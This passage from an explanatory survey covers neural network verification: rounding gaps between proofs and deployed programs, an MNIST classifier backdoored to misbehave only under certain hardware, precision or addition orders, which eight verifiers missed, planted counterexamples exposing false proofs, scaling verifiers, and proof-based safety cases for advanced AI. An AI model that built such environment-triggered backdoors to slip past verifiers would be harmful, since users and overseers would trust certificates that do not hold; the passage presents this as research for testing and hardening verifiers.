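Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) make a more general argument in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds enclose the exact, real-number output, and practically sound if they enclose every output that the deployed program can produce. Careful rounding inside the verifier ensures only theoretical soundness. They prove that practical soundness can fail even for a single sum of known numbers. Interval arithmetic that rounds its bounds outwards always encloses the exact sum, but for some numbers, adding them in a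 different order gives a floating-point result outside the interval. Sorting the numbers by size first doesn't prevent this, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would help only if the deployed network used exact arithmetic too.

To test actual verification tools, they altered an MNIST classifier so that the computing environment, instead of the input, triggers a hidden behaviour. The network classifies 98.11 per cent of the test digits correctly while the behaviour is dormant and 0.11 per cent once it is triggered. One altered network, run on a graphics processor, was accurate when it received ten images at a time and almost always wrong when it received them one at a time.

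Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers on such networks, including DeepZ, DeepPoly, MIPVerify and β-CROWN. All eight detected the behaviour in the easiest of four tests but missed it in two others, where it depended on numerical precision in one and a rare order of addition in the other. The precision trigger worked on real machines. The addition-order failure is less alarming in practice, because that network behaved normally in all eight environments the researchers tried.

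In an honestly trained network, rounding usually changes the outputs only slightly, and a proof that the right class leads by a clear margin, rather than by anything above zero, allows for that. But people do download networks from strangers, and a margin in the real-number model doesn't protect against behaviour that someone has deliberately built to appear only in the deployed network. Such failures don't always require tampering. Szász and colleagues cite work by Shanmugavelu and others, who created adversarial inputs just by changing the order of operations.

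They offer no finished remedy, but they do identify a case where interval arithmetic is practically sound. The deployed program must always perform the same operations in the same order, and the interval arithmetic must follow that order with the same precision and rounding rules. Fixed-point arithmetic is another option because it makes rounding errors easier to bound. Both approaches would restrict how engineers can deploy the network and might make it slower.

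Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to define. If judges accept inputs that violate a property only within a tolerance, one tool can prove the original property while another refutes the relaxed one. In 2026, the competition organisers therefore required counterexamples to lie exactly inside X. A counterexample whose output missed the unsafe set by at most 0.0001 still earned points but could no longer disprove another tool's "holds". Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference program used to decide such cases also relies on floating-point arithmetic.

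### Catching faulty verifiers

A programming error can also make a verifier give wrong answers. In the 2023 competition, Marabou returned "holds" for every instance of the vision transformer benchmark, and those results later turned out to be unsound. This is another reason to doubt ACT's perfect score on the same benchmark in 2026.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, found a way to run such checks without waiting for another tool to disagree. They planted counterexamples in networks by training each network towards two conflicting goals. The first was to misclassify a chosen point, but only by a narrow margin, since a larger one would have made the point easier to find. The second was to correctly classify inputs found by PGD attacks during training. A network can forget old attack points while it learns new ones, so they kept training on the points from the latest 300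 rounds.

They then attacked the finished networks with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with a second collection of attacks, and kept only the counterexamples that none of these found. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks. In the two networks they measured, the planted counterexamples lay on average less than 0.001 from correctly classified inputs, which helps explain why the attacks missed them.

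Every "holds" verdict on these 206 instances is false. α,β-CROWN gave ten false proofs when it split on activations, and NeuralSAT also gave ten. Both tools computed bounds with the same library, which mishandled a layer that averages overlapping blocks of pixels. Because they shared this fault, comparing their verdicts, as the competition does, would not have exposed it. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, on networks with tanh activations and on vision transformers. PyRAT gave none, though it could not process the transformers.

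The library's developers fixed their error after Zhou and colleagues shared the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, although its developers suspect the connection to an external solver. No tool gave a false proof on the plain ReLU networks in the benchmark, so the results suggest that the risk of a false proof is greater for layers that a tool has only recently begun to support, not that verifiers are usually wrong.

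A more thorough remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a small, separate program can check. Some tools already do this, and the competition's organisers name it as a long-term goal for every "holds" verdict. Users would then have to trust the checker instead of the whole verifier. The proof would still assume exact real-number arithmetic unless it also covered the rounding in the deployed program.

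### How large a network can be

The largest network in the competition is VGG16, with 138 million parameters, and the proofs for it cover only small neighbourhoods of single photographs. A verifier has to store the network's weights and the matrices that describe its linear bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, treat GPU memory as the main obstacle to larger networks and divide this data between GPUs with two techniques from the training of large models.

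The first technique splits both the weights and the bound matrices. On a network with a single hidden layer and about a billion weights, it cut the peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 GB. But in deeper networks it has to use interval arithmetic for some intermediate bounds. With six layers, the final bounds differed by more than 700 from those computed on a single GPU, so they were still sound but too loose to be useful.

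Their second technique stores only the weights in pieces and reassembles each layer when the verifier needs it. The bounds are bit-for-bit identical to those from a single GPU, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks. With this technique, they also proved a robustness property of the larger CIFAR-100 network in the competition, which has 3.8 million parameters. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that with branch and bound, the adjustable slopes α, which the verifier stores for each neuron, take up more memory than the weights, so spreading the weights over more GPUs won't solve the memory problem.

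Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are also harder to enclose. Their attention step turns scores s₁, …, sₙ into weights

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)),

and uses them to average information from different positions in the input. With two scores that each lie between −1 and 1, a weight can range from 0.12 to 0.88. Interval arithmetic bounds the numerator and the denominator separately and arrives at a range from 0.07 to 3.69, although no weight can exceed 1. The scores are themselves products of neuron values, so the network doesn't become linear even when the state of every ReLU is fixed. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) both concern this step.

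The α,β-CROWN team simplified its vision transformers to make verification feasible. The models have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters each, and the team replaced the usual normalisation, which depends on the input, with one that is a fixed linear map after training. These models classify about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. A language model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is more than 13,000 times as large.

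Language models are hard to verify for several reasons besides their size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and no obvious distance measure places prompts with the same meaning close together. Each token the model produces also becomes part of its next input, so a claim about a whole answer involves a long chain of reachable sets, as it does for a controller. Finally, nobody has a formula that defines which answers are harmful.

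The safeNLP benchmark avoids most of this by verifying a small classifier that screens sentences. Its developers rewrite a sentence in many ways, some with the help of a language model, turn each version into a point with 30 coordinates, and use the smallest box containing these points as X. A proof covers all the versions they generated, but a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The box also contains points that don't correspond to any sentence.

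*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes relating kinds of transformers to simpler models of computation whose abilities mathematicians already understand, such as automata, which read an input one symbol at a time and move between states. This might establish what a given architecture can and cannot do, without enclosing the activations of a particular network.

### Proofs as a safety case for advanced AI

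In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose basing the safety of powerful AI systems on proofs. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

Small versions of this already exist. The competition benchmark Cersyve covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables. For each task, a network marks some states as safe, and the verifier has to show that every marked state obeys the safety constraint and that the controller always takes the system from one marked state to another. If both hold, a system that starts in a marked state never violates the constraint. Both conditions are input-output properties of one network that combines the controller with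 the system's equations, and X is the entire state space instead of a ball around one example.

The argument against relying on such proofs for advanced AI is that all three components get harder at once. Nobody can write equations for how a person will react to a chatbot's advice, as they can for a pendulum's motion. "No harm" is much harder to specify than "don't enter this region". The verifier would have to process networks thousands of times larger than the transformers that today's tools have difficulty verifying, and the validity of its certificate would still depend on how the deployed program rounds numbers.

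Supporters can reply that the guarantee explicitly depends on the world model, so it reveals an assumption that testing leaves implicit. They can also extend the idea behind safeNLP from screening inputs to screening actions, so that the proof has to cover only a small program that blocks any action it can't show to be safe. This works where someone can describe the dangerous actions using measurable quantities, as with a robot arm or a power grid. It is much less promising for a system that acts mainly by talking to people, because the program would have to recognise harmful advice, and there is still no specification of harmful advice to verify it against.
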